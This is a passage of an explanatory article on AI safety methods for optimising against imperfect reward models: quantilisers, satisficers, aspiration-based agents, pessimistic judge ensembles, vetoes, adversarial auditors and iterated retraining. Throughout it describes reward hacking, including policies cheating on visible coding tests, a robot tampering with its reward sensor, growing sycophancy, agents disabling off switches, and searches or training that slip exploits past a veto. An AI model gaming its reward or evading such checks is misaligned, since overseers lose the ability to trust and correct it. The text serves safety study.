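On school mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues pooled four small language models. Average accuracy rose from 44% to 66% when one of the weaker models wrote the answers, compared with 63% for the best version of best-of-n. When the strongest model wrote them, accuracy rose from 82% to 84%, no better than best-of-n. They also show that pooling helps much less when models make the same mistakes. In a simplified case, ten equally good models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 help less than two independent ones.

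Tuning tolerates a judge of almost any average quality, provided that the graded sample contains the mistakes that matter. These tests had known correct answers, so grading thousands of outputs took no human effort. If people had to rate chat replies instead, a sample of 200 would have an 82% chance of containing no example of an exploit that occurs once in 1,000 replies. The judge would then look perfect on the sample, and tuning would raise the optimisation pressure as far as it could.

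## Choosing at random among high-scoring options, or settling for enough

A developer who can't find a judge's worst errors can still limit the harm they do by not always taking the top-scoring option. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a design in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantiliser ranks its options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market. If it maximises its winnings, its goal gives it no reason to avoid causing a crash.

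### The algorithm and its bound

A quantiliser needs a base distribution over options, such as how likely a person would be to take each action. The fraction q is a share of that distribution's probability, not of the number of options. With a language model, a developer could approximate a quantiliser with q = 0.05 by drawing 1,000 replies from the base policy, keeping the 50 that the judge scores highest, and returning one of them at random. At q = 1, a quantiliser copies the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over everything the base distribution might produce.

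The bound takes two lines to prove. Write Q(a) for the base probability of action a and P(a) for the quantiliser's. Actions in the top fraction become at most 1/q times as likely, and all the others drop to zero, so P(a) ≤ Q(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any number from zero upwards. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over the actions gives

average harm under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × average harm under the base distribution

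At q = 0.1 the quantiliser does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and at q = 0.01 at most 100 times as much.

The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds even if the judge is random or was built by someone who wanted the system to fail. But the bound is low only if the base distribution is safe on average. If ordinary behaviour causes an average of £1 of damage per use, a quantiliser with q = 0.05 could cause an average of £20.

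Taylor also proved that quantilising gives the highest average score possible under a strict limit on harm. The limit is meant for developers who know nothing about which actions are harmful, and it keeps expected harm to at most 1/q times that of the base distribution for every possible pattern of harm. This requires that no action be more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, because all the harm might come from that one action. A q-quantiliser maximises the average score within this limit by giving the top-scoring action as much probability as allowed, then the next one, and so on until the probability runs out.

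Best-of-n has the same limit, with n in place of 1/q, but only the highest-ranked outputs reach it. A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good.

In the rare-exploit example, where one output in 1,000 is an exploit worth −20, exploits make up 0.001/0.05, or 2%, of the quantiliser's choices at q = 0.05. The other 98% come from the top 4.9% of ordinary outputs, whose average value is 2.07. The expected true value is 0.98 × 2.07 − 0.02 × 20, or about 1.6.

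| q | Share of exploits | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −20 |

The peak occurs close to q = 0.05 and is slightly higher than the 1.4 that best-of-20 achieves. The peak would be the same if the exploits scored a million, because only the ranking matters. At q = 0.001 the exploits fill the top fraction, so every choice is an exploit. The developer doesn't need to know which outputs are exploits, but q has to stay well above the exploits' share of the base distribution.

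### Rewards that are wrong in a few places

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to agents whose observed reward is sometimes false because of a bug, a faulty sensor or the agent's own tampering. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

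They first proved that no agent can handle this problem without some assumption about the corruption. For any set of true rewards, there is another possible set that swaps the good and bad states, and corruption can make the agent observe exactly the same rewards under both. An agent that does well under one set therefore does badly under the other.

They then assumed that at most k of the N states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Specifically, with rewards between 0 and 1, at least half the states must be worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth must be worth 0.9 or more, and so on. Their quantilising agent visits every state, then settles in a random one whose observed reward is at least δ. With the best choice of δ, its average loss compared with an agent that knows the true rewards is at most

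1 − (1 − √(k/N))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold δ is 0.968. At least 3.2% of states pass it, and at most about 3.2% of those are corrupt, so the agent earns at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94. Under the same assumptions, agents that maximised expected reward could lose nearly everything, even if they tried to allow for the corruption.

Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and earned a true reward of 0.03 or less. The quantilising agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 with four goal tiles, depending on δ, but only between 0.05 and 0.38 with one. Its results also varied widely between runs, as expected from an agent that commits to a tile at random.

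Other kinds of randomness did not work nearly as well. A softmax agent, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated value, earned at most 0.11. If many actions lead to the same corrupt state, choosing randomly among them doesn't avoid it. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies can fail in the same way, because most of them may get their reward from one corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues designed a more general agent whose candidate policies draw their rewards from separate sets of states. But it has to evaluate every possible policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

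### When the guarantee holds

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) worked out which kinds of error favour a quantiliser over its two extremes, imitation and full optimisation. Carey treats true value as the proxy score plus a hidden part, negative where the judge overrates an option. All the designer knows about the base distribution is that the hidden part averages at least −k over it.

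If the judge never underrates anything, a quantiliser guarantees a true value of at least

average proxy score of the quantiliser − k/q

and no other strategy has a better guarantee, provided that q is chosen well. In the rare-exploit example, k is 0.03 and the average proxy score at q = 0.05 is 2.23. The guarantee is 2.23 − 0.6, or 1.63, which is exactly what the quantiliser achieves.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the judge can also underrate options. Carey shows that it falls by a further c × (1 − q)/q if the judge can underrate them by up to c. At q = 0.05 and c = 1 that is 19 points, so the guarantee in the example would drop from 1.6 to −17.4. This happens because underrated and overrated options can cancel out in the average error. A base distribution might contain many actions that are a little better than they look and a few that are disastrous, with an average error near zero.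 The quantiliser could then pick the disastrous actions and miss the underrated ones. MIRI lists a similar weakness in quantilisers, which behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

A quantiliser is the wrong choice for other kinds of error. If the judge can underrate options by any amount but never overrates them by more than c, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the score, which loses at most c, or copying the base distribution. If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee. A quantiliser therefore best suits a judge whose errors are nearly all overestimates, and whose overestimates are rare or small in ordinary behaviour.

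Carey's experiments used three simulated tasks. In one, a car had to get over a hill quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game where the player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. People supplied 380 to 3,835 demonstrations of each task. To build a quantiliser, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction.

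Agents trained by reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks and got lower true scores than the quantilisers. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The abstract's claim that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore overstates the results. The quantilisers may have done worse than imitation partly because a network trained on a small share of the demonstrations only approximates a true quantiliser.

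That difficulty doesn't arise for a language model when q is fairly large, because developers can sample from the base policy directly. The selection methods that Khalaf and colleagues tuned are similar to quantilisation. Soft best-of-n, for instance, returns one of n samples, so it can't make any output more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy, and it has the same kind of bound on harm. But sampling becomes impractical if q is one in a billion. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one contributor calls training a quantiliser an open problem, and the community reference page *Quantilization* describes quantilisation as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

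### Objections to quantilisers

The bound covers a single choice, and most agents make many. If an agent quantilises each of five choices separately at q = 0.05, a sequence of five actions can become 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times as likely as under the base distribution. Suppose the agent writes a program one line at a time, and five lines that look harmless individually would together delete a database. If an ordinary programmer might write that combination once in 3.2 million programs, the quantiliser could write it every time.

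If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each choice, the factor stays at 20. Developers who can't assume this could apply q to the whole plan instead, which also keeps the factor at 20 but gives up much of the gain. For example, if the score is the sum of five independent standard normal parts, quantilising each part raises the average total by 10.3 points, compared with 4.6 for quantilising the whole plan. The factor can also exceed 20 again once the agent makes a second plan.

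Another objection is that a safe base distribution may contain nothing useful. A quantiliser can't choose an action that the base distribution never produces, and it rarely chooses one that is much rarer than q. If one in a million of the plans a person might write contains a cure for a disease, a quantiliser needs q = 0.000002 to choose such a plan half the time. The bound then allows 500,000 times the base distribution's average harm. Taylor's title limits the claim to "limited optimization". The objection has little force for a task where the best 5% of ordinary attempts would be good enough, but it is much more serious for tasks that people can't do.

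The base distribution may also contain the harmful plan. Suppose 3% of human programmers cheat on a test of their code, and cheating earns the top score. A quantiliser with q = 0.05 then cheats 60% of the time. If the base is the imitator from the earlier example, which had a 1% chance of pressing a forbidden button, the quantiliser could press it 20% of the time. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the base distribution. Developers could filter out known bad behaviour or raise q, but they would first have to know roughly how common harmful actions are in the base distribution.

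A more general worry is power-seeking, which here means keeping options open, for example by staying switched on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates it with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Swapping death with either fruit turns any preference ordering that ranks death highest into one that favours survival. There are two fruits, so twice as many orderings favour survival as favour death. A decision rule is "retargetable" if changing its goal in this way changes its choice, and Turner and Tadepalli prove that retargetable rules tend to choose from the larger set of outcomes.

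Their theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. That includes a quantiliser whose base distribution treats all outcomes alike, so randomising alone doesn't remove the tendency. But Taylor's proposal relies on a base distribution that makes some outcomes less likely than others. If people would disable an off switch in one of ten million cases, a quantiliser with q = 0.05 does so in at most one of 500,000, whatever its goal. The theorem also counts possible goals without weighting them by how likely developers are to give them to an agent. It therefore weakens the claim that mild optimisation is safe in general, but not the bound for a well-chosen base distribution.

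### Why a satisficer may still go to extremes

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea to describe how people decide when they can't compare every possibility. A threshold alone doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent will choose, so satisficing is not necessarily safer than maximising.

An agent that draws options from a base distribution until one passes the threshold is a quantiliser whose q is the share of options that pass. Raising the threshold therefore has the same effect as lowering q. The theorems of Kwa and colleagues on rising thresholds describe this kind of selection.

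An agent that instead searches for a plan above the threshold has no such limit, because the highest-scoring plan also passes and the agent has no reason to reject it. Uncertainty may even make extreme plans attractive. If an agent wants to be as sure as possible of having at least 20 apples, buying 10,000 is safer than buying 20. The agent could also build a maximiser and delegate the task to it. To avoid this last problem, Taylor proposed using a quantiliser, which would rarely delegate to a maximiser if such plans were rare in the base distribution.

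### Aiming for a target

*Aspiration-based designs* (Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with a target, called an aspiration, for some measured quantity such as apples bought or a change in temperature. The agent tries to meet the target on average, rather than to reach at least that amount. Exceeding the target is a failure, so the agent has no reason to maximise the quantity.

Hitting an average is not safe by itself, however. Heitzig and colleagues imagine an agent told to restore the Earth's temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the average comes out right. Their algorithm tries to avoid this by aiming for the target at every step:

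1. For each available action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest average total it could still achieve afterwards.
2. It gives each action its own target, which is the overall target if that lies within the action's range and the nearest end of the range otherwise.
3. It picks one action whose target is at or below the overall target and one whose target is at or above it, and chooses between them at random so that the average is right.
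4. After seeing the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position within the range that is now possible.

In their example, a household robot aims to get 2.5 apples on average. It gets none if it stays at home, and it can buy three or six if it walks to the market. The bus gets it there only two-thirds of the time, so taking the bus yields between two and four apples on average. If the robot considers only staying at home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys three apples. If it considers the bus, it takes it, because the target of 2.5 is within the bus's range, a quarter of the way from two to four. If it reaches the market, it sets a new target a quarter of the way from three to six, which is 3.75. Two-thirds of 3.75 is 2.5, so the overall average matches the original target.

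Heitzig and colleagues prove that the algorithm always meets its target on average if the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. The proof does not show that the agent meets the target safely. The basic algorithm lets the agent choose the two actions in step 3 arbitrarily, and the researchers leave the criteria for choosing safe ones to later instalments.

If the measured quantity is a learned judge's score, the design tolerates errors that make bad outputs score far above the target. In the rare-exploit example, where exploits score 10, an agent that returns outputs scoring close to 2 avoids them and gets a true value of about 2. But it could also average a score of 2 by returning an exploit 20% of the time and an output that scores 0 otherwise, for a true value of −4. If the exploits scored 2 instead of 10, they would make up about 8% of the outputs scoring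 between 1.9 and 2.1, and the average true value of those outputs would be about 0.1. A quantiliser with q = 0.05 would still average a true value of 1.6, because it spreads its choices over a wider range of scores.

The design also gives up any improvement beyond the target, so developers have to know where to set it. Tasks with several requirements need several targets. Heitzig and colleagues suggest replacing the single target number with a set of acceptable results, such as at least two apples and one pear for no more than one euro each. *Outlook*, a later post in the same series, sketches how the algorithm could handle this.

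The algorithm assumes a finite model of the world that the agent can work through completely, which is unrealistic for large problems. An earlier project, *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning*, tried to learn such behaviour by trial and error instead. It showed promise on multi-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs. It fell short in more complex settings, where the algorithm was difficult to get to converge.

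## Discounting doubtful scores, vetoing bad options and retraining the judge

Quantilisers and targets leave the judge's scores unchanged and limit what the system does with them. Developers can also mark down options that the judge is unsure about, use the judge only to reject bad options, or keep retraining it as the system's behaviour changes.

### Scoring by a low estimate

Pessimism means scoring an option by a low estimate of its value where the judge is uncertain. Developers usually gauge that uncertainty by training several judges, called an ensemble, and checking how far their scores for the same output differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean of the judges' scores with two pessimistic rules. One takes the lowest score, and the other takes

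mean − λ × variance

where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an output.

Suppose five judges score one reply 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10, and all five give another reply 3. The first reply ranks higher by mean score, 3.6 to 3, but the second ranks higher by lowest score, 3 to 2. The second also ranks higher under the variance penalty, because the first reply's scores have a variance of 10.24, which lowers its total to −1.5 at λ = 0.5.

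The mean can still fail when most of the judges share an error. In the rare-exploit example, a bad output has a true value of −20, but a judge it fools scores it 10. If it fools one judge in five, its mean score is −14, but if it fools four, its mean score is 4, higher than almost any ordinary output's. Using the lowest score instead gives −20 in both cases and fails only when an exploit fools all five judges. If a tenth of the exploits do that, the ensemble is equivalent to the tenfold-better judge described earlier, whose best n was about 150 instead of 20.

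Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with openly available models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxy judges had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The five judges in each ensemble learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

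With best-of-n, neither pessimistic rule led to over-optimisation, even at 12,500 samples, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single judge achieved, and with noisy labels they were up to about 75% higher. In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single judge, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and the resulting policy was clearly worse.

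Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human comparisons in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave them 25 judges for every size and task. Judges of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet two judges from different pretraining runs chose different winners from 16 outputs more than half the time.

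Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs worked best. With the largest judges, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the base policy's summaries 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for the average single judge. The rule for combining scores mattered less, and using the lowest score did worse overall than the alternatives. The evidence for pessimistic rules over plain averaging therefore comes mainly from Coste and colleagues' experiments with simulated labels.

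Taking the lowest score also requires the judges' scores to have the same zero point. The zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, so one judge's scores could always be the lowest just because its zero point differs. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

### Errors that all the judges share

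Eisenstein and colleagues then found several patterns that reinforcement learning had exaggerated and that every judge in the ensemble rewarded. In the human data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length and shared much longer sequences of characters with the source text. When the judges scored factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

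The researchers suggest that disagreement between judges is informative when outputs are hard to classify but similar to the training data. Far from that data, the judges can all extrapolate the same wrong rule, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error survives averaging. If the errors of J judges have equal variances and an average correlation of ρ, averaging the scores reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent judges would:

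effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.25, five judges are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and 100 are equivalent to 3.9. Adding more judges can't raise this above 1/ρ, which is 4 here.

They also bound the harm from selection. If each judge's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1, then with one judge the winner of 1,000 outputs scores at most 3.7 points above its true value on average. With five judges at ρ = 0.25, the bound is 2.4, and adding more judges at the same ρ never brings it below 1.8. This assumes the tails of the error are no heavier than a normal distribution's, which rules out rare, very large errors like those in the exploit example.

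Disagreement among the judges doesn't measure the error they share. If all five score a reply 8, the reply may be worth 8, or it may be worth 2 and every judge may have overrated it by 6. Developers need outside evidence to tell these cases apart. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because random errors in its scores look the same as errors that all the others share. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with independent errors can solve this problem, and suggest pairing an exact checker with a separate judge.

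The problem also appears in recent training runs. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on school mathematics problems against several evaluators at once. Its reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but accuracy eventually fell while the reward kept rising. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) tried to get the benefit of an ensemble while running only one judge. They copied some of a judge's layers eight times, trained the copies on preference data and averaged them into a single network. Policies trained against this network generally reached higher gold scores than those trained against ensembles of four judges, but their gold scores still fell after peaking.

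### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Pessimism doesn't require an ensemble. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) replaces best-of-n with a method that draws many outputs and accepts one at random, with a probability that rises with its score above a cut-off. The result approximates a policy trained under a chi-squared penalty. With a suitable setting, its true value falls short of any comparison policy's by at most roughly

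√( C × e² )

where e² is the judge's mean squared error on the base policy's outputs, and C is how much more likely the comparison policy makes its own outputs, on average, than the base policy does. Unlike with best-of-n, drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee.

The guarantee is useful for a judge with many small errors but not for one with a few huge ones. In the rare-exploit example, e² is 0.001 × 30², or 0.9. For a policy that picks at random from the truly best 5% of outputs, C is 20, so the square root is 4.2. That policy is only about 2.1 points better than the base policy, so the method could do worse than no optimisation and still satisfy the guarantee.

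In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume, as Laidlaw and colleagues do, that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy. Many possible true rewards fit this assumption, so the researchers look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward across all of them.

The worst case has an exact formula. With both rewards again measured in standard deviations, the true reward is r times the proxy, plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If a policy raises the average proxy reward by g and has a chi-squared divergence of χ² from the base policy, then

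gain in true reward ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

The first term is the real improvement that comes with the higher proxy reward, and the second is the most the error can subtract from it. The earlier bound from Laidlaw and colleagues penalised the policy for the whole of χ². Part of that divergence only moves the policy towards higher proxy scores, and an error uncorrelated with those scores can't reduce the improvement through that part, so the new formula subtracts g².

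For the rare-exploit judge with the chi-squared penalty used earlier, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.33 to about 0.45.

The bound covers only policies that stay within what the base policy sometimes does. Elsewhere the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward, so there is no limit to how bad the worst case can be. Developers also have to choose r, and a smaller value makes the policy more cautious. Liu and colleagues trained for worst-case reward, and in five simulated environments they report better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method achieved. They also report higher average rewards and less variation across a wide range of correlations. In a variant where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, developers can see which weights would do the most harm.

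### Letting the judge only reject

A judge has less influence if it can reject options but not choose among the rest. Something else then makes the choice, such as a person, a separate judge or a random draw from the base policy. The judge can still miss a harmful option or veto a harmless one.

Suppose a base policy produces 10,000 plans, of which 10 are harmful, and a veto catches 95% of the harmful plans but wrongly rejects 2% of the harmless ones. On average, it rejects 9.5 harmful plans and about 200 harmless ones. The veto classifies about 98% of all plans correctly, but harmful plans are so rare that roughly 95% of its rejections are false alarms. On average, 0.5 harmful plans and about 9,790 harmless ones get through. The chance of picking a harmful plan at random therefore falls from 1 in 1,000 without the veto to about 1 in 20,000 with it.

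A stricter veto produces fewer misses but more false alarms. The table gives invented figures for three settings.

| Veto | Harmful plans missed | Harmless plans rejected | False alarms among rejections | Harmful plans among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20% | 0.2% | 71% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Moderate | 5% | 2% | 95% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Strict | 1% | 20% | 99.5% | 1 in 80,000 |

If a rejected plan can simply be replaced by drawing another, the strict veto adds little work, since it takes 1.25 draws on average to get a plan that passes. But if people have to review every rejection, they will read about 200 plans for each harmful one they find. False alarms also do harm when they reject the best options. A veto that learned from familiar plans might reject unusual ones, and a plan for curing a currently incurable disease would probably be unusual.

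When a plan is picked at random from those that survive the veto, it matters how many harmful plans the judge misses, but not how much it overrates them. A harmful plan that the judge rates as superb is no more likely to be picked than one it rates as barely acceptable, or than any other survivor.

This changes when a search picks the winner. Suppose a separate veto misses 5% of the exploits at random, and best-of-n with the rare-exploit judge chooses among the surviving outputs. About one surviving output in 20,000 is then an exploit. Best-of-1,000 returns an exploit about 5% of the time, and its expected true value is about 2.1, compared with −11.5 without the veto. Best-of-100,000 returns an exploit more than 99% of the time. The search isn't optimising against the veto, but it favours exploits, so a large enough search finds one that the veto missed. If the rare-exploit judge also acted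 as the veto and rejected low scores, it would stop none of the exploits, because they all score 10.

Retrying has a similar effect. If a system can keep rewording a harmful plan, and the veto has an independent 5% chance of missing each version, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of 45 versions will pass.

Training against the veto removes the protection more thoroughly. Suppose the veto recognises 19 of 20 equally common kinds of harmful output, so that at first it misses 5% of harmful outputs. If training then gives no reward to rejected outputs and a high reward to the kind that passes, the system stops producing the 19 recognised kinds and produces more of the other. Eventually the veto misses every harmful output, although nobody has changed it. Developers can avoid this by keeping the veto out of training and using it only when the system runs. But if they keep adjusting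 the training until few outputs trigger the veto, their adjustments also select for outputs that pass it.

### Thresholds and cautious estimates of harm

Developers can also use thresholds during training. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies rewards that combine several component scores, each of which stops tracking quality above some threshold. The researchers trained the policy to raise each score to its threshold but not beyond, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights so that a score counts for less once it reaches its threshold.

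This design tolerates large errors above the thresholds because the policy gains nothing from exceeding them. However, developers have to measure true value to find the thresholds, and Moskovitz and colleagues found that the right levels depend on how the components correlate. A threshold chosen for one component alone may therefore be wrong once training includes the others.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a veto that allows for uncertainty about how the world works. Suppose two hypotheses fit the evidence. One has a 90% probability and implies a 0.1% chance that an action causes harm. The other has a 10% probability and implies a 20% chance. The weighted average is about 2%, which might be low enough to allow the action. The cautious veto would use the 20% estimate, provided that the second hypothesis counts as plausible.

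If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the real chance of harm can't be higher than the cautious estimate. Bengio and colleagues derive conditions under which this holds with high probability, but they leave open how to turn the theory into a practical safeguard. Caution also causes false alarms, because the more hypotheses count as plausible, the more likely one of them is to predict harm from a harmless action.

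### Training an auditor against an adversary

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use something like a veto in training, but they first train it to resist attack. They train one language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A second network, the Auditor, examines the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability that a response is genuine. The Hacker gets a higher reward if it also fools the Auditor, and the Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's new exploits.

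The Auditor needs examples of exploits to learn from, but not every high-scoring response is an exploit. The researchers therefore picked Hacker responses that scored higher than the response people had preferred. They also required the change in internal representation from the rejected response to the Hacker response to be in an unusual direction, unlike the change from the rejected response to the preferred one.

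They then froze the Auditor and trained a fresh policy on

reward model's score × (Auditor's probability)^γ

where γ sets the severity. If the Auditor is nearly certain that a response is an exploit, the response earns almost nothing, however high its original score. The formula works as intended only for positive scores, since it would also move a negative score up towards zero.

In one experiment, models could cheat on coding tasks by exploiting the visible tests. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the policy.

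| Training method | Share of responses that cheat | Share of held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Average of several reward models | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor gave the best results and also did best in tests of flattery and excessive length, but cheating was still nearly five times as common as before training. Beigi and colleagues argue that a frozen Auditor is safe because ordinary training exerts less pressure than the Hacker did. That may not be true of a longer run or a more capable policy.

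The experiments also suggest that exploits spread between tasks. A Hacker that learned only to cheat at coding became 22.5% more sycophantic, although nobody had rewarded it for this. An Auditor trained on one task also helped suppress exploits in others.

### Retraining on what optimisation now produces

Developers can pause the optimisation, have people compare the policy's latest outputs, and retrain the judge on those comparisons before continuing. This adds exploits to the judge's training data soon after optimisation has made them common.

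Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate how much this helps. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain in gold score is

d × (α − β log d + β log k)

which is β × d × log k more than a single round covering the same distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of about 1.4. Splitting that distance into four rounds raises the gain to about 3.2.

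The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same, so that each new judge is as reliable near the current policy as the first judge was near the base policy. It also assumes that the distances from successive rounds, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, add up. Taken literally, these assumptions would allow unlimited progress, because each round could run to its own peak and gain another 1.4. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if there are too many rounds or if each round covers too little distance. They also note that retraining doesn't recover the value lost to ordinary noise, which is part of α.

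*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds using simulated feedback. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the judges came closer to the gold standard, but the gains also diminished, contrary to the simple formula. Starting each round from the base policy was reliable but limited what later rounds could achieve. Policies started from other points often failed to recover from over-optimisation in the early rounds, so a better judge doesn't necessarily repair a policy that was over-optimised against an earlier one.

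Collecting new labels is slow, so some researchers try to update the judge without them. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the judge access to the policy's internal activity and update a small part of the judge at every training step. For each prompt, the judge learns from a pair of responses, the one it scored highest and the one it scored lowest. This raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on a dialogue benchmark and by 6.3 points on summaries.

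The method can help the judge keep up with changes in the policy, but it adds no information about what people want. If an exploit has the highest score, the judge will treat it as the better response and learn to favour it even more. Only an outside check, such as a human label, would correct that.

### Asking while the system learns

Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent might get around their information bound by continually learning human preferences. The designer could give feedback after seeing what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes when it is unsure. The agent might also find evidence of what the designer wants in its surroundings.

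In the earlier example with a million groups of outcomes, the designer had to supply at least 2.33 bits for every group, or 2.33 million bits in total. If the agent first finds out which group is attainable and then asks, the designer has to supply information about that group alone, and the minimum drops to 2.33 bits.

That saving requires the agent to ask before it acts and to recognise which outcomes to ask about. An agent that is confidently wrong about an exploit would have no reason to ask. Marklund and colleagues leave open when online learning would prevent a catastrophe.

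### What retraining cannot fix

More labels reduce random mistakes but not mistakes the labellers share. If each labeller has an independent 25% chance of choosing the wrong output, a majority of three is wrong about 16% of the time and a majority of nine about 5%. If the same trick fools them all, the majority is wrong however many labellers there are. People who thought the robot hand was grasping the ball would have approved of the same behaviour in every round, and each round would have made the judge more confident about it. Gao and colleagues' formula, like their other gold-model results, does not account for shared mistakes.

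Retraining can even make shared mistakes more harmful. It removes the exploits that people notice, so continued optimisation favours the ones they don't. More rounds of the same labelling cannot help with this, but better labelling can, for instance if labellers have more time, better tools or a way to check what happened after the output was used.

Retraining also corrects behaviour only after it has occurred. Suppose a deployed system handles 100,000 requests between rounds of retraining, and one in 10,000 leads to serious harm. About ten people would be harmed before developers could retrain the judge on any of these cases. Retraining ten times as often would reduce this to about one person per round, if the developers noticed the problem immediately.

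Developers can avoid some of this delay by labelling outputs before release, but this catches only harm that people can recognise from the output itself. Labellers might spot a dangerous instruction in a chat reply, for example, but miss a control-program error that appears only under heavy load. OpenAI could restore the earlier model after its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but if a power company's software caused a blackout, restoring the earlier program would not undo the harm.
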